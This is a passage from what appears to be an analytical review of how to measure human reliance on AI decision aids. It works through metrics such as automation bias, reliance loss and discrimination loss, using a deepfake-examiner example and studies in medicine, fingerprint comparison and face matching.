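Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four earlier studies, which they report included 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions in total. In all four, clinicians answered before they saw the advice.

| Study | Participants | Cases | Accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 radiologists | 120 scans | 80% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 medical professionals | 20 traces | 70% |
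| Spine X-rays | 7 orthopaedists | 12 images | 78% |
| Endoscopy | 274 specialists and trainees | Up to 90 short videos each | 80% |

The X-ray study used a trained neural network, and the others used simulated AI. Endoscopy accounts for about 12,000 of the decisions, so the combined results mostly describe that study. The separate results were:

| | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
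| Agreement rate | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Share of agreements that were wrong | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changed answers, as a share of all cases | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.59 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

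The agreement rates for MRI and X-ray are almost identical, but the orthopaedists changed their answers four times as often as the radiologists. Most of the radiologists' agreement with the AI came from first answers that already matched its advice. The 71% agreement rate does not show that they almost never gave up a right answer for wrong advice, or that they rejected corrections far more often than they accepted them.

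Agreement rates also do not show how often the human and the AI were both wrong. ECG readers agreed with the AI about as often as endoscopists did, but more than a quarter of the ECG readers' agreements were wrong, compared with about a tenth of the endoscopists'.

Reliance also varied within studies. ECG novices who received advice without explanations changed their answers on about a quarter of cases, always to the AI's answer. In every other combination of experience and explanation, participants changed their answers on fewer than a tenth of cases. Radiologists with below-median confidence made only changes for the better when the AI gave just its answer, but made more changes for the worse than for the better when it added a heat map.

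Campagner and colleagues use such results to recommend a kind of AI for each group of users, but some groups are too small to support a recommendation. For the less confident radiologists who saw no heat map, the 95% interval for automation bias was 0.01 to 4.00, which is compatible with almost no automation bias or a lot of it. The highest influence index, 0.27 for X-ray, comes from seven people judging 12 images each.

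Negative values of appropriate influence also need careful interpretation. A radiologist who correctly says "no lesion", sees that the AI agrees and remains equally confident adds nothing to the appropriate reliance score. One who starts at the top of the six-point confidence scale can't add anything, because their confidence can't rise. The chance calculation doesn't allow for unchanged confidence, so correct experts whose confidence doesn't change can appear to rely on the AI less appropriately than chance. The high self-anchoring bias is better evidence that the radiologists rejected useful advice, because it doesn't depend on confidence. Campagner and colleagues describe no confidence ratings for the ECG study, so its score may not be comparable with the others.

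Two of their other MRI results conflict with their more detailed figures. The influence index is 0.00 overall, but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup. They also report that radiologists would avoid one error for every 19 images read with the AI, but counting the radiologists' decisions directly gives roughly one in 90. Radiologists changed their answers on 6% of images, and improvements exceeded deteriorations by 18% of those changes, for a net gain on about 1% of images. The figure of 19 comes from a formula that uses the spread of error rates between radiologists.

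The studies give good reason to look beyond agreement, but less reason to replace it with a composite score. The clearest findings, such as the radiologists' resistance to corrections, come from counts that a reader can interpret without a model of chance.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Calculation | Display A | Display B | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers / all cases | 77.5% | 79.5% | Whether people judged the advice or just followed more of it |
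| Agreement rate | Final answers matching the advice / all cases | 81.5% | 94.5% | Agreement that existed before the advice |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice / first disagreements | 42% | 83% | Whether the switches helped |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice | 60% | 87.5% | Whether people would have made the same errors anyway |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected / all right advice | 13% | 4% | How people respond when right advice contradicts them |
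| RAIR | Corrections accepted / corrections offered | 0.50 | 0.86 | Responses to wrong advice |
| RSR | Wrong advice resisted / wrong advice that contradicts a right first answer | 0.73 | 0.23 | Responses to right advice |
| Automation bias | Odds of giving up a right answer, relative to resisting wrong advice | 0.36 | 3.62 | Errors the person and tool shared from the start |
| Detrimental algorithmic aversion (self-anchoring bias) | Odds of rejecting a correction, relative to accepting one | 1.00 | 0.14 | Responses to wrong advice |
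| Weight of advice | Distance moved / distance to the advice | Numerical answers only | Numerical answers only | Whether the move helped |
| Appropriate reliance (Campagner and colleagues) | Beneficial decisions and changes in confidence / all cases | 0.185 to 0.865 | 0.205 to 0.885 | How much of the score comes from confidence |
| Appropriate influence | Appropriate reliance, corrected for chance | Needs confidence ratings | Needs confidence ratings | The value of confidence that rightly stays the same |
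| Influence index | Rise in chance-corrected agreement | 0.27 | 0.53 | Whether the influence helped |

A laboratory choosing between the displays needs at least accuracy, RAIR and RSR, and the number of cases each is based on. It should also publish the eight counts separately for fake and genuine images. An examiner who abandons a correct answer may have called a fake image genuine or a genuine image fake, and none of the measures in the table distinguishes these errors.

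## Measuring what reliance costs, and comparing the team with its members

With display A, examiners accepted 60% of the detector's wrong answers, which would count as heavy over-reliance by the usual measure. But they were right on 155 of the 200 images, and would have been right on 160 if they had accepted all of the detector's answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published experiments. Researchers who count accepted errors conclude that a team follows its tool too much, even when the team does worse than the tool and so seems to follow it too little.

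Guo and colleagues blame the definition because it makes the assessment of reliance depend on whether the advice proved right, which an examiner can't know in advance. Fok and Weld had already called this "outcome-graded" reliance. They distinguished it from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following the advice had the better expected outcome. Counting outcomes also gives every wrong choice the same weight, although choosing the worse of two nearly equal options does little harm.

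### Comparing people with an ideal judge

Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary judge who sees the case, the person's first answer and the tool's answer. This judge knows how often the person and the tool are right on cases of that kind, and picks the answer with the better expected result. The comparison uses five quantities:

- The reliance level is the share of disagreements on which the person ends up with the tool's answer. If people record a first answer, it is the same as the switch fraction.
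- The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the tool or always following the person, whichever is higher.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the ideal judge's score.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the score of an ideal judge who has to follow the tool as often as the people did, but picks the best cases for doing so.
- B is the score the people actually achieved.

People over-rely if their reliance level is above the ideal judge's and under-rely if it is below. The framework then divides their shortfall into two parts:

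reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

To apply this to the 200 images, suppose that each is either a close-up portrait (type X) or a group photograph (type Y), which any examiner can see. The examiners and the detector disagree on 64 images:

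| | Disagreements | Detector right | Examiner right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Type Y | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 64 | 42 | 22 |

On another 118 images, both are right from the start. Always following the detector gives 118 + 42 = 160 right answers and always following the examiner gives 118 + 22 = 140, so the baseline is 160. The ideal judge follows the detector on type X and the examiner on type Y, which gives 118 + 34 + 16 = 168. The best reliance level is therefore 40/64, or 62.5%, and the benchmark of 168 is eight images above the baseline.

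| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements on which examiners followed the detector | 27 | 53 |
| Reliance level | 27/64 = 42% | 53/64 = 83% |
| Best cases for following it that often | 27 of type X | All 40 of type X and 13 of type Y |
| Expected right answers from following | 27 × 34/40 = 22.95 | 34 + 13 × 8/24 = 38.33 |
| Expected right answers from not following | 13 × 6/40 + 16 = 17.95 | 11 × 16/24 = 7.33 |
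| Mis-reliant benchmark, including the 118 | 158.9 | 163.7 |
| Actual score | 155 | 159 |
| Reliance loss | (168 − 158.9)/8 = 1.14 | (168 − 163.7)/8 = 0.54 |
| Discrimination loss | (158.9 − 155)/8 = 0.49 | (163.7 − 159)/8 = 0.58 |

By this definition, examiners under-rely on the detector with display A and over-rely on it with display B. With either display, the two losses add up to more than 1, which means the team did worse than the baseline.

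Examiners followed the detector in 13 too few cases with display A and 13 too many with display B. Following it too rarely lost 9.1 right answers, while following it too often lost only 4.3, because the detector is far more likely to be right than the examiner on type X, and the examiner has a smaller advantage on type Y. A measure that recorded only the distance from 62.5% would rate the two displays as equally bad.

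Separating the losses also suggests different remedies. Examiners who underestimate the detector in general may only need to know its accuracy. If they follow it on the wrong images, they need help recognizing when it is right and when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues concede that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

The table pools all examiners, which can hide opposite mistakes. If half of them always followed the detector and half never did, the pooled reliance level would be 50%, close to the best level. Guo and colleagues avoid this by matching the ideal judge to each participant's reliance level.

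### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. The first was Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, in which the AI alone did better than the people who saw its advice. The ideal judge did only slightly better than the AI, because people's own answers added little to the AI's. A team therefore could not have beaten the AI by much, whatever explanation the researchers showed.

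It could still help explain why some displays worked better than others. People who saw the AI's answer with a statement of its accuracy did better than those who saw it with a heat map. Both groups had similar reliance losses, so the first group did better because they were better at choosing which cases to follow the AI on.

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions. The teams did beat both the people and the AI working alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirms that people followed it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

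In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or error rates. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

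### When a false alarm costs five times as much as a miss

So far, every wrong answer has counted the same. The framework also accepts other scoring rules, so an assessor can enter the actual costs. Suppose that calling a genuine image fake costs 5 and calling a fake genuine costs 1. An examiner who is p sure that an image is fake should then answer "fake" only if the expected cost of a false alarm is lower than that of a miss:

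5 × (1 − p) < p, or p > 5/6

The eight outcomes don't distinguish false alarms from other errors, so the calculation needs more assumptions. It assumes that half of the images in every group are fake, including those on which examiners adopted the detector's answer. It also assumes that casework has the same mix of images as the test, that right answers do no harm, and that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each error. Someone also has to choose the number five by judging harm, because no test of the detector can determine it.

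The best answer now depends on who says "fake" as well as on the type of image:

| | Really fake | Really genuine | Cost if all called "fake" | Cost if all called "genuine" | Whose answer is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X, detector says "fake" | 17 | 3 | 15 | 17 | Detector's |
| Type X, examiner says "fake" | 3 | 17 | 85 | 3 | Detector's |
| Type Y, detector says "fake" | 4 | 8 | 40 | 4 | Examiner's |
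| Type Y, examiner says "fake" | 8 | 4 | 20 | 8 | Detector's |

The advice for the last row is now the opposite of what it was earlier. When the examiner calls a group photograph fake and the detector calls it genuine, the examiner is right two times out of three. That is below the five-in-six threshold for answering "fake", so "genuine" is the safer answer. The ideal judge now follows the detector on 52 of the 64 disagreements, or 81%, at a cost of 15 + 3 + 4 + 8 = 30.

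Half of all errors are false alarms, so the average error costs 3. Always following the detector causes 22 errors on the disagreements, at a cost of 66, while always following the examiner costs 126. The baseline is therefore 66 and the gap is 36. The 18 errors that the examiner and the detector share cost the same in every case, so they do not affect the comparison.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
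| Errors on the disagreements | 27 | 23 |
| Their cost | 81 | 69 |
| Lowest possible cost at the same reliance level | 37 | 33 |
| Reliance loss | (37 − 30)/36 = 0.19 | (33 − 30)/36 = 0.08 |
| Discrimination loss | (81 − 37)/36 = 1.22 | (69 − 33)/36 = 1.00 |

The lowest possible cost for display A is 37, compared with 126 for never following the detector. Following it on the 20 portraits that only the examiner calls fake lowers the cost by 82, and following it on seven of the group photographs that only the examiner calls fake lowers it by 1 each. For display B, following the detector on the best 52 images lowers the cost to 30, and the 53rd adds 3, so the lowest possible cost is 33.

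With these costs, nearly all of display A's loss comes from following the detector on the wrong images, whereas with equal costs most of it came from following the detector too rarely. Display B is still better than display A, but only because false alarms make up half of the errors. If they still made up half of the examiners' errors but more than about 77% of the detector's, display A would be better, because its users adopt fewer of the detector's errors.

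### What the ideal judge is allowed to know

The losses depend heavily on what information the assessor gives the ideal judge. With equal costs again, the same decisions give these results:

| What the judge can use | Benchmark | Best reliance level | Display A: reliance loss, discrimination loss | Display B: reliance loss, discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only overall accuracy | 160 | 100% | Undefined | Undefined |
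| Image type | 168 | 62.5% | 1.14, 0.49 | 0.54, 0.58 |
| Enough to know who is right on every image | 182 | 66% | 0.68, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.55 |

In the first row, the benchmark equals the baseline, so both formulas divide by zero. In the last row, the judge follows advice exactly when the advice is right. The framework was meant to replace this standard, which grades reliance by outcomes, but an assessor who counts enough detail as information ends up applying it again.

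Guo and colleagues let their ideal judge use everything in the case. For a deepfake, that could include compression traces that no examiner can see, and scoring people against the benchmark would then again penalize them for what they couldn't know. An assessor who wants a fair standard should include only signals that examiners can perceive, and say which ones. The choice of signals also affects studies of explanations. A heat map gives no new information to an ideal judge who has already made full use of the image, but it may help a person who hasn't.

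Estimating the benchmark from limited data is difficult too. If every case is unique, calculating it from the observed results treats the ideal judge as knowing each answer, which makes the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues use this estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check on separate data that the groups aren't too fine. Their three reanalyses rely mainly on the upper bound, but the lower bound led to the same conclusions.

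Even the simple example rests on few cases. The detector was right on eight of the 24 disagreements of type Y, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 18% to 53%. If the true rate were above 50%, the ideal judge would always follow the detector, and there would be no eight-image gap to use as a unit.

A court may also have reasons to care about every error that an examiner accepts from the tool. A person wrongly linked to a crime is harmed just as much when following the tool was a reasonable choice. Grading reliance by the examiner's strategy could also let a laboratory excuse almost any accepted error as a reasonable decision. The decision-theoretic losses are suited to judging an examiner's choices or redesigning a display, but a court that wants to know how often the whole procedure goes wrong needs the final error rates.

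### Person, tool, team and fixed rule

A team has complementary performance if it does better than both the person alone and the tool alone. In the framework's terms, it has to beat the rational baseline. Fok and Weld would also count a team that reaches its decisions using fewer resources.

The comparison should include a mechanical combination, a fixed rule that merges the examiner's first answer with the tool's. The rule can pick one of the two answers according to the type of case, or average two scores, as researchers have done with face examiners and algorithms. If the rule does better than examiners who see the tool's advice, showing them the advice is a poor way to combine the two judgements.

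| Who decides | Right out of 200 | Right on the 64 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner alone | 140 (70%) | 22 |
| Detector alone | 160 (80%) | 42 |
| Examiner with display A | 155 (77.5%) | 37 |
| Examiner with display B | 159 (79.5%) | 41 |
| Fixed rule: detector on type X, examiner on type Y | 168 (84%) | 50 |
| Perfect choice between their answers | 182 (91%) | 64 |

Both displays help the examiner, but neither team is complementary. Five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report accuracy on the initial disagreements, as in the last column. This measure excludes the images on which the examiner and the detector initially agreed. It should still be reported with the detector's own score, because the examiner using display B scored 41 out of 64, while the detector alone would have scored 42.

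The fixed rule's 84% is probably too high, because the same images were used to write the rule and to test it. A laboratory would have to test it on new images. The rule also requires the examiner to give an answer before seeing the advice. When the rule overrides that answer on a portrait, the result is a conclusion that no person has reached, which would be awkward if the examiner had to defend it in court.

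No rule that chooses between the two answers can correct the 18 shared errors. If the examiners' and the detector's errors were unrelated, they would share only about 12, and always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would get 188 images right instead of 182. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the correlation between human and tool errors as one of the main quantities in its analysis. A slightly less accurate tool may therefore help the team more if its mistakes differ from the examiners'.

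Informative confidence scores also improve team performance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the confidence was more informative, people were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's, and by a larger margin. Measuring the systems' accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

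The standard "better than the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the team. If an examiner and a detector are both truly 80% accurate, each will score a little above or below 80% on a test of 200 images, and the baseline is the higher score. If their scores vary independently, this baseline will be about 1.6 percentage points too high on average. An assessor can avoid this by using earlier data to choose which of the two the team must beat.

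### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

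The result depended on who was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

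Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This may be only part of the explanation, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who mostly keeps their own answer will stay close to the better partner's score when they are the stronger one, and far below it when the AI is stronger.

Teams lost accuracy on tasks that required choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). Forensic comparison and deepfake detection are tasks of this kind. On tasks such as writing, teams seemed to gain (g = 0.19), but the confidence interval included zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

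This meta-analysis now mainly describes older systems, most of which were not generative. Its average also hid a change over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. Its successor by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies. It uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and updates itself as new papers appear.

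| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 comparison with the better of the person and the AI uses 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The other results can't show whether adding a person to the AI was worthwhile. When the researchers removed eight outliers from the 54 experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. The agents could also have misread papers, and the human checks covered 30 papers at each stage.

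In the newer studies, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People would also gain by following an AI that outperforms them more often, so this finding is consistent with the earlier doubts about explanations. Teams that divided the work between the person and the AI did better by both standards, although these studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

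Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

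When people had explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, teams seemed to do better (g = 0.3), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain this result. It would be easy to test whether feedback helps examiners by having them practise on images with known answers.

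### Judging separately and settling disagreements

A person and a tool can also be combined without showing the person the tool's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without having seen the AI's answer. At least one person therefore supports every final answer, which isn't true of a fixed rule that can overrule the examiner.

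The researchers reanalyzed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest. They paired up people who had answered without advice and calculated what each pair would have decided together with the AI. They compared the accuracy of these combined decisions with that of people who had seen the AI's advice. The combined decisions were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, although the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points.

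People who saw advice they disagreed with mostly kept their own answer:

| | Person who sees the advice | Second person who judges independently |
|---|---|---|
| Ends up with the AI's answer when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Ends up with the AI's answer when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |

The second person sided with the AI's wrong answers much more often, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so siding with it more often improved accuracy overall. Converting the two columns to d′ gives 0.43 for the person who sees the advice and 0.48 for the second person. These figures come from averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that the second person was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the procedure mainly reduced reliance loss.

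If so, advised people might have gained as much by simply following the AI more. Berger and colleagues say this about Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, on which the AI was far more accurate than people. They also compared the procedure with advice that included explanations or a statement of the AI's accuracy. The procedure was better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three involved hotel reviews, because a second person who is nearly guessing can't reliably decide which answer is right.

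The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the procedure uses more labour. A second person judged between 20% and 49% of cases, while the advised people worked alone. A stricter test would give each of them a colleague to consult on the same number of cases.

Beating advised people is also easier than beating the AI. Where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the procedure narrowed the gap but did not necessarily close it. In the 200-image example, the second examiner would have to be right on more than 42 of the 64 disagreements, or about 66%, to beat the detector. If this examiner sided with the detector at the rates in the table, they would be right on about 40, for a total of 158 correct answers. That is better than display A, slightly worse than display B, and worse than the detector alone.

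The second examiner's skill therefore matters. Berger and colleagues sorted people into three skill levels. When a strong colleague settled the disagreements, a weak first judge did 17 percentage points better than when receiving advice. When the colleague was also weak, the first judge did about one point worse than with advice. A laboratory could save its best examiners for disputed images. In the example, they would make 64 extra judgements.

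Those examiners would have to work without seeing either earlier answer. They should also receive some undisputed images, because an examiner who gets only disputed ones knows that a colleague and the detector have disagreed. The people in the ten datasets didn't know their answers would settle a disagreement, so no one has yet tested how examiners would behave in that role.

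## Results from fingerprint and face comparison

Most participants in the experiments described so far were volunteers who knew researchers were testing them. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) instead tested working fingerprint examiners who believed they were doing casework. Face comparison experiments have mostly used volunteers, but some also measure how well people perform without the tool, which the fingerprint study didn't.

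### Fingerprint examiners in what they took for casework

All 23 examiners were qualified to testify in court, and they worked through their usual website for remote casework. The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched for each in a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. Half the searches returned 10 candidates and half returned 20. The researchers made five versions of each list, one without the matching print and four with it at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom.

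Each examiner received one version of each list at random and had to judge every candidate on it, even after finding a match. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. The matching print was in 1,832 of the 3,680 lists, and the examiners missed it 502 times (27.4%) by answering "exclusion" or "inconclusive".

| Position of the matching print | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Very top | 26.2% |
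| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Very bottom | 26.3% |

Position had no significant overall effect on these misses, though a modest effect is still possible. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the top position and the other three combined would run from about −2 to 7 percentage points.

Examiners did spend longer on the same print when it was at the top, and they missed more matches when they were quick. Dror and Wertheim therefore fitted a model of misses that included both position and time, and found that position mattered more in quick comparisons. By their published coefficients, examiners quick enough to miss 35% of matches at the top miss about 41% of those lower down. In slow comparisons the difference reverses, with about 22% missed at the top and 17% lower down. The two effects roughly cancel out, which helps explain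 why the overall rates are so similar.

The result for quick comparisons is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because the examiners chose how long to look. Quick decisions about top candidates may often be easy ones, and examiners may decide quickly about candidates further down the list because they no longer expect a match. Dror and Wertheim caution that the link between time and errors is only a correlation.

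The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these, the examiner identified more than one print on the same list. Examiners knew that a list could contain only one match, so Dror and Wertheim treat these as possible clerical errors, such as a double click on the wrong button. The other 12 also clustered near the top of the list.

This clustering doesn't prove that position misled anyone, because the software puts the most similar prints first. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred when the true match was further down the same list. But the examiners judged each candidate separately, and a close lookalike could be convincing whatever came after it. Examiners also made only four false identifications on 20-candidate lists that contained the match, and all four were among the possible clerical errors. In each,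 the examiner had also identified another print on the list, perhaps the right one.

Later papers often reduce these findings to a simple effect of position. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) says that examiners more often called the top print a match, whether or not it was one. The original study found no significant overall difference of this kind for true matches. It did find one for false matches, but similarity between the prints could explain it.

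The false identifications also look more serious when counted per list than per comparison. The 12 that were probably not clerical amount to 0.02% of comparisons but 0.33% of lists, or about one search in 300. Both rates could be higher with a database of millions, which would contain closer lookalikes. No group compared the same prints without a ranked list, so the study can't show how much of the 27.4% miss rate the software caused. Exclusions alone came to about 15% of matching prints, twice the rate in the FBI/Noblis test, but Dror and Wertheim had deliberately left out clear marks.

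### Averaging an examiner's rating with an algorithm's

For faces, researchers have tried combining answers that examiners and algorithms gave independently. NIST describes a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues with 184 participants: 87 professional face examiners, 13 "super-recognisers" with exceptional natural ability, and 84 fingerprint examiners and students without training in face comparison. Everyone rated 20 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, and the researchers ran four algorithms dating from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs.

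The professionals did better than the untrained groups, and the best algorithms did about as well as the professionals. Combining two examiners' ratings improved accuracy, but combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm improved it more. This is complementary performance, but a fixed rule combined the ratings, so the study can't show what examiners would do if they saw the algorithm's rating first.

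The AUC suits ratings like these, but 20 pairs are too few to estimate the error rates at any one cutoff. If the researchers used the same 20 pairs to choose the best of the four algorithms, the combined result may also be slightly too high. NIST adds that the study did not test the combination in casework.

Face algorithms have improved a lot since the early studies. Phillips said in 2018 that the best algorithm from three years earlier would have only matched an average untrained student. By 2024, many leading algorithms in the agency's ongoing tests were more than 99.9% accurate on good-quality photographs. These figures aren't directly comparable with human scores. Many algorithm tests pair every face in a database with every other, so most of the different-person pairs are easy to tell apart, whereas tests for people use lookalikes.

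Results on a test designed for people are more informative. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested a modern network on 168 pairs of faces that earlier algorithms had often got wrong, and it made no errors. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the best systems perform worse with poor lighting and low-quality images. Algorithms have also matched people of different sexes or races, a mistake that a human reviewer should easily catch.

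### Labels that move people's judgements

In a 2020 experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 376 volunteers saw pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different". Biometric Update's *Research volunteers throw humans under the facial recognition bus* reports that the labels changed how certain the volunteers were, although they could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The main measure was therefore a rating of certainty. In signal-detection terms, the labels seem to have shifted the volunteers' criterion towards "same" on some pairs and "different" on others.

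Carragher and Hancock point out that there were only 12 pairs, that half of the labels were wrong, and that nobody measured how the volunteers performed without labels. The experiment shows that a label can influence people, but not whether an accurate system would help them.

Biometric Update also concludes that people go along with an algorithm more readily than with another person. Its evidence is that 8% of the volunteers said they distrusted computers to make identity decisions, while 18% said they distrusted other people. But Kokje and colleagues report that performance was the same whether the advice supposedly came from a computer or a person.

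Telling people to ignore the advice may not stop it from influencing them. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people did better with correct labels than with wrong ones, whether or not the researchers had told them to disregard the labels. Participants also made more errors with wrong labels after a round in which every label was correct and they got feedback.

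### Better with the system, worse than the system

Carragher and Hancock measured the same people with and without advice. Online volunteers first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84, either alone or with answers from a simulated system based on the researchers' real network. The real network had made no errors, so the researchers made the simulated system answer wrongly on the pairs closest to the threshold. In the first two experiments, the simulated system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, and the participants knew how accurate it was.

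| | First half, alone | Second half | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice (first experiment) | 74.9% (d′ 1.59) | 75.1% (d′ 1.64) | |
| "Same" or "different" | 75.5% (d′ 1.67) | 83.5% (d′ 2.34) | 97.6% (d′ 3.96) |
| "Same" or "different", with a similarity score | 76.2% (d′ 1.63) | 86.6% (d′ 2.52) | 97.6% (d′ 3.96) |

Accuracy and d′ lead to the same conclusion here, but that conclusion depends on the comparison. People clearly did better with the advice than without it, though they would have done much better still by accepting all of it.

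With the simpler kind of advice, participants averaged about 70 correct answers, against 82 for the system. The system made only two errors that they could correct, so the average participant must have overruled between 12 and 14 of its correct answers. Participants also accepted some of its wrong answers. When the system wrongly labelled a different-person pair "same", accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower with the advice than without it. A study that counted only accepted errors would have reported over-reliance, although rejecting correct advice caused far more of these participants' mistakes.

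In the last of their five experiments, Carragher and Hancock had one version of the system make errors only on pairs that more than 89% of people get right alone. Participants still often failed to correct it, so the difficulty of the pairs does not fully explain why people missed the system's errors.

A follow-up with 160 volunteers used an easier test and a system that was 95% accurate. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, again below the system's, although 74 participants equalled or beat it. Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it and 30 said they didn't. Those who trusted it improved more, by a median of 10 percentage points against about 6, but they also accepted 47% of its errors, compared with 33% in the other group. Measuring over-reliance alone would make the group that improved less appear to have used the system better. However, each participant saw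 only two errors, so the difference between 47% and 33% is imprecise.

None of these participants were examiners. Examiners might catch more of the system's errors, but they might also overrule it more often when it is right.

### Stated accuracy, rare impostors and similarity ratings

In three experiments, Kokje and colleagues varied how they presented advice from a real algorithm that was about 93% accurate. The experiments had 94, 78 and 75 participants, who were not recruited as examiners. The main measure was the percentage of answers participants got right, which was much lower in all three experiments when the algorithm was wrong.

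Participants in the first experiment were told that the algorithm was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy. The algorithm was the same in all three conditions. People did best when they were told nothing, but the conditions didn't differ significantly, so this is poor evidence for hiding a tool's accuracy from examiners. Thirty people beat the algorithm without advice and 30 beat it with the "95%" label, so that label raised average performance but not the number of people who beat the algorithm.

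The second experiment varied how many pairs showed different people. At a border, these mismatches would be impostors, who are rare. Blocks of 40 pairs contained 20, four or two mismatches. Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure when mismatches are this rare. In the block with two, someone who answered "match" every time would have scored 95%, compared with the algorithm's 92.5%.

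The signal-detection measures did show a change, with people having little bias in the balanced block but leaning towards "match" in the other two. An assessor studying border checks should therefore report the share of impostors missed, and include enough impostors to estimate it. The difficulty of two or four pairs could largely determine the result in this study, especially since Kokje and colleagues did not rotate the pairs between blocks.

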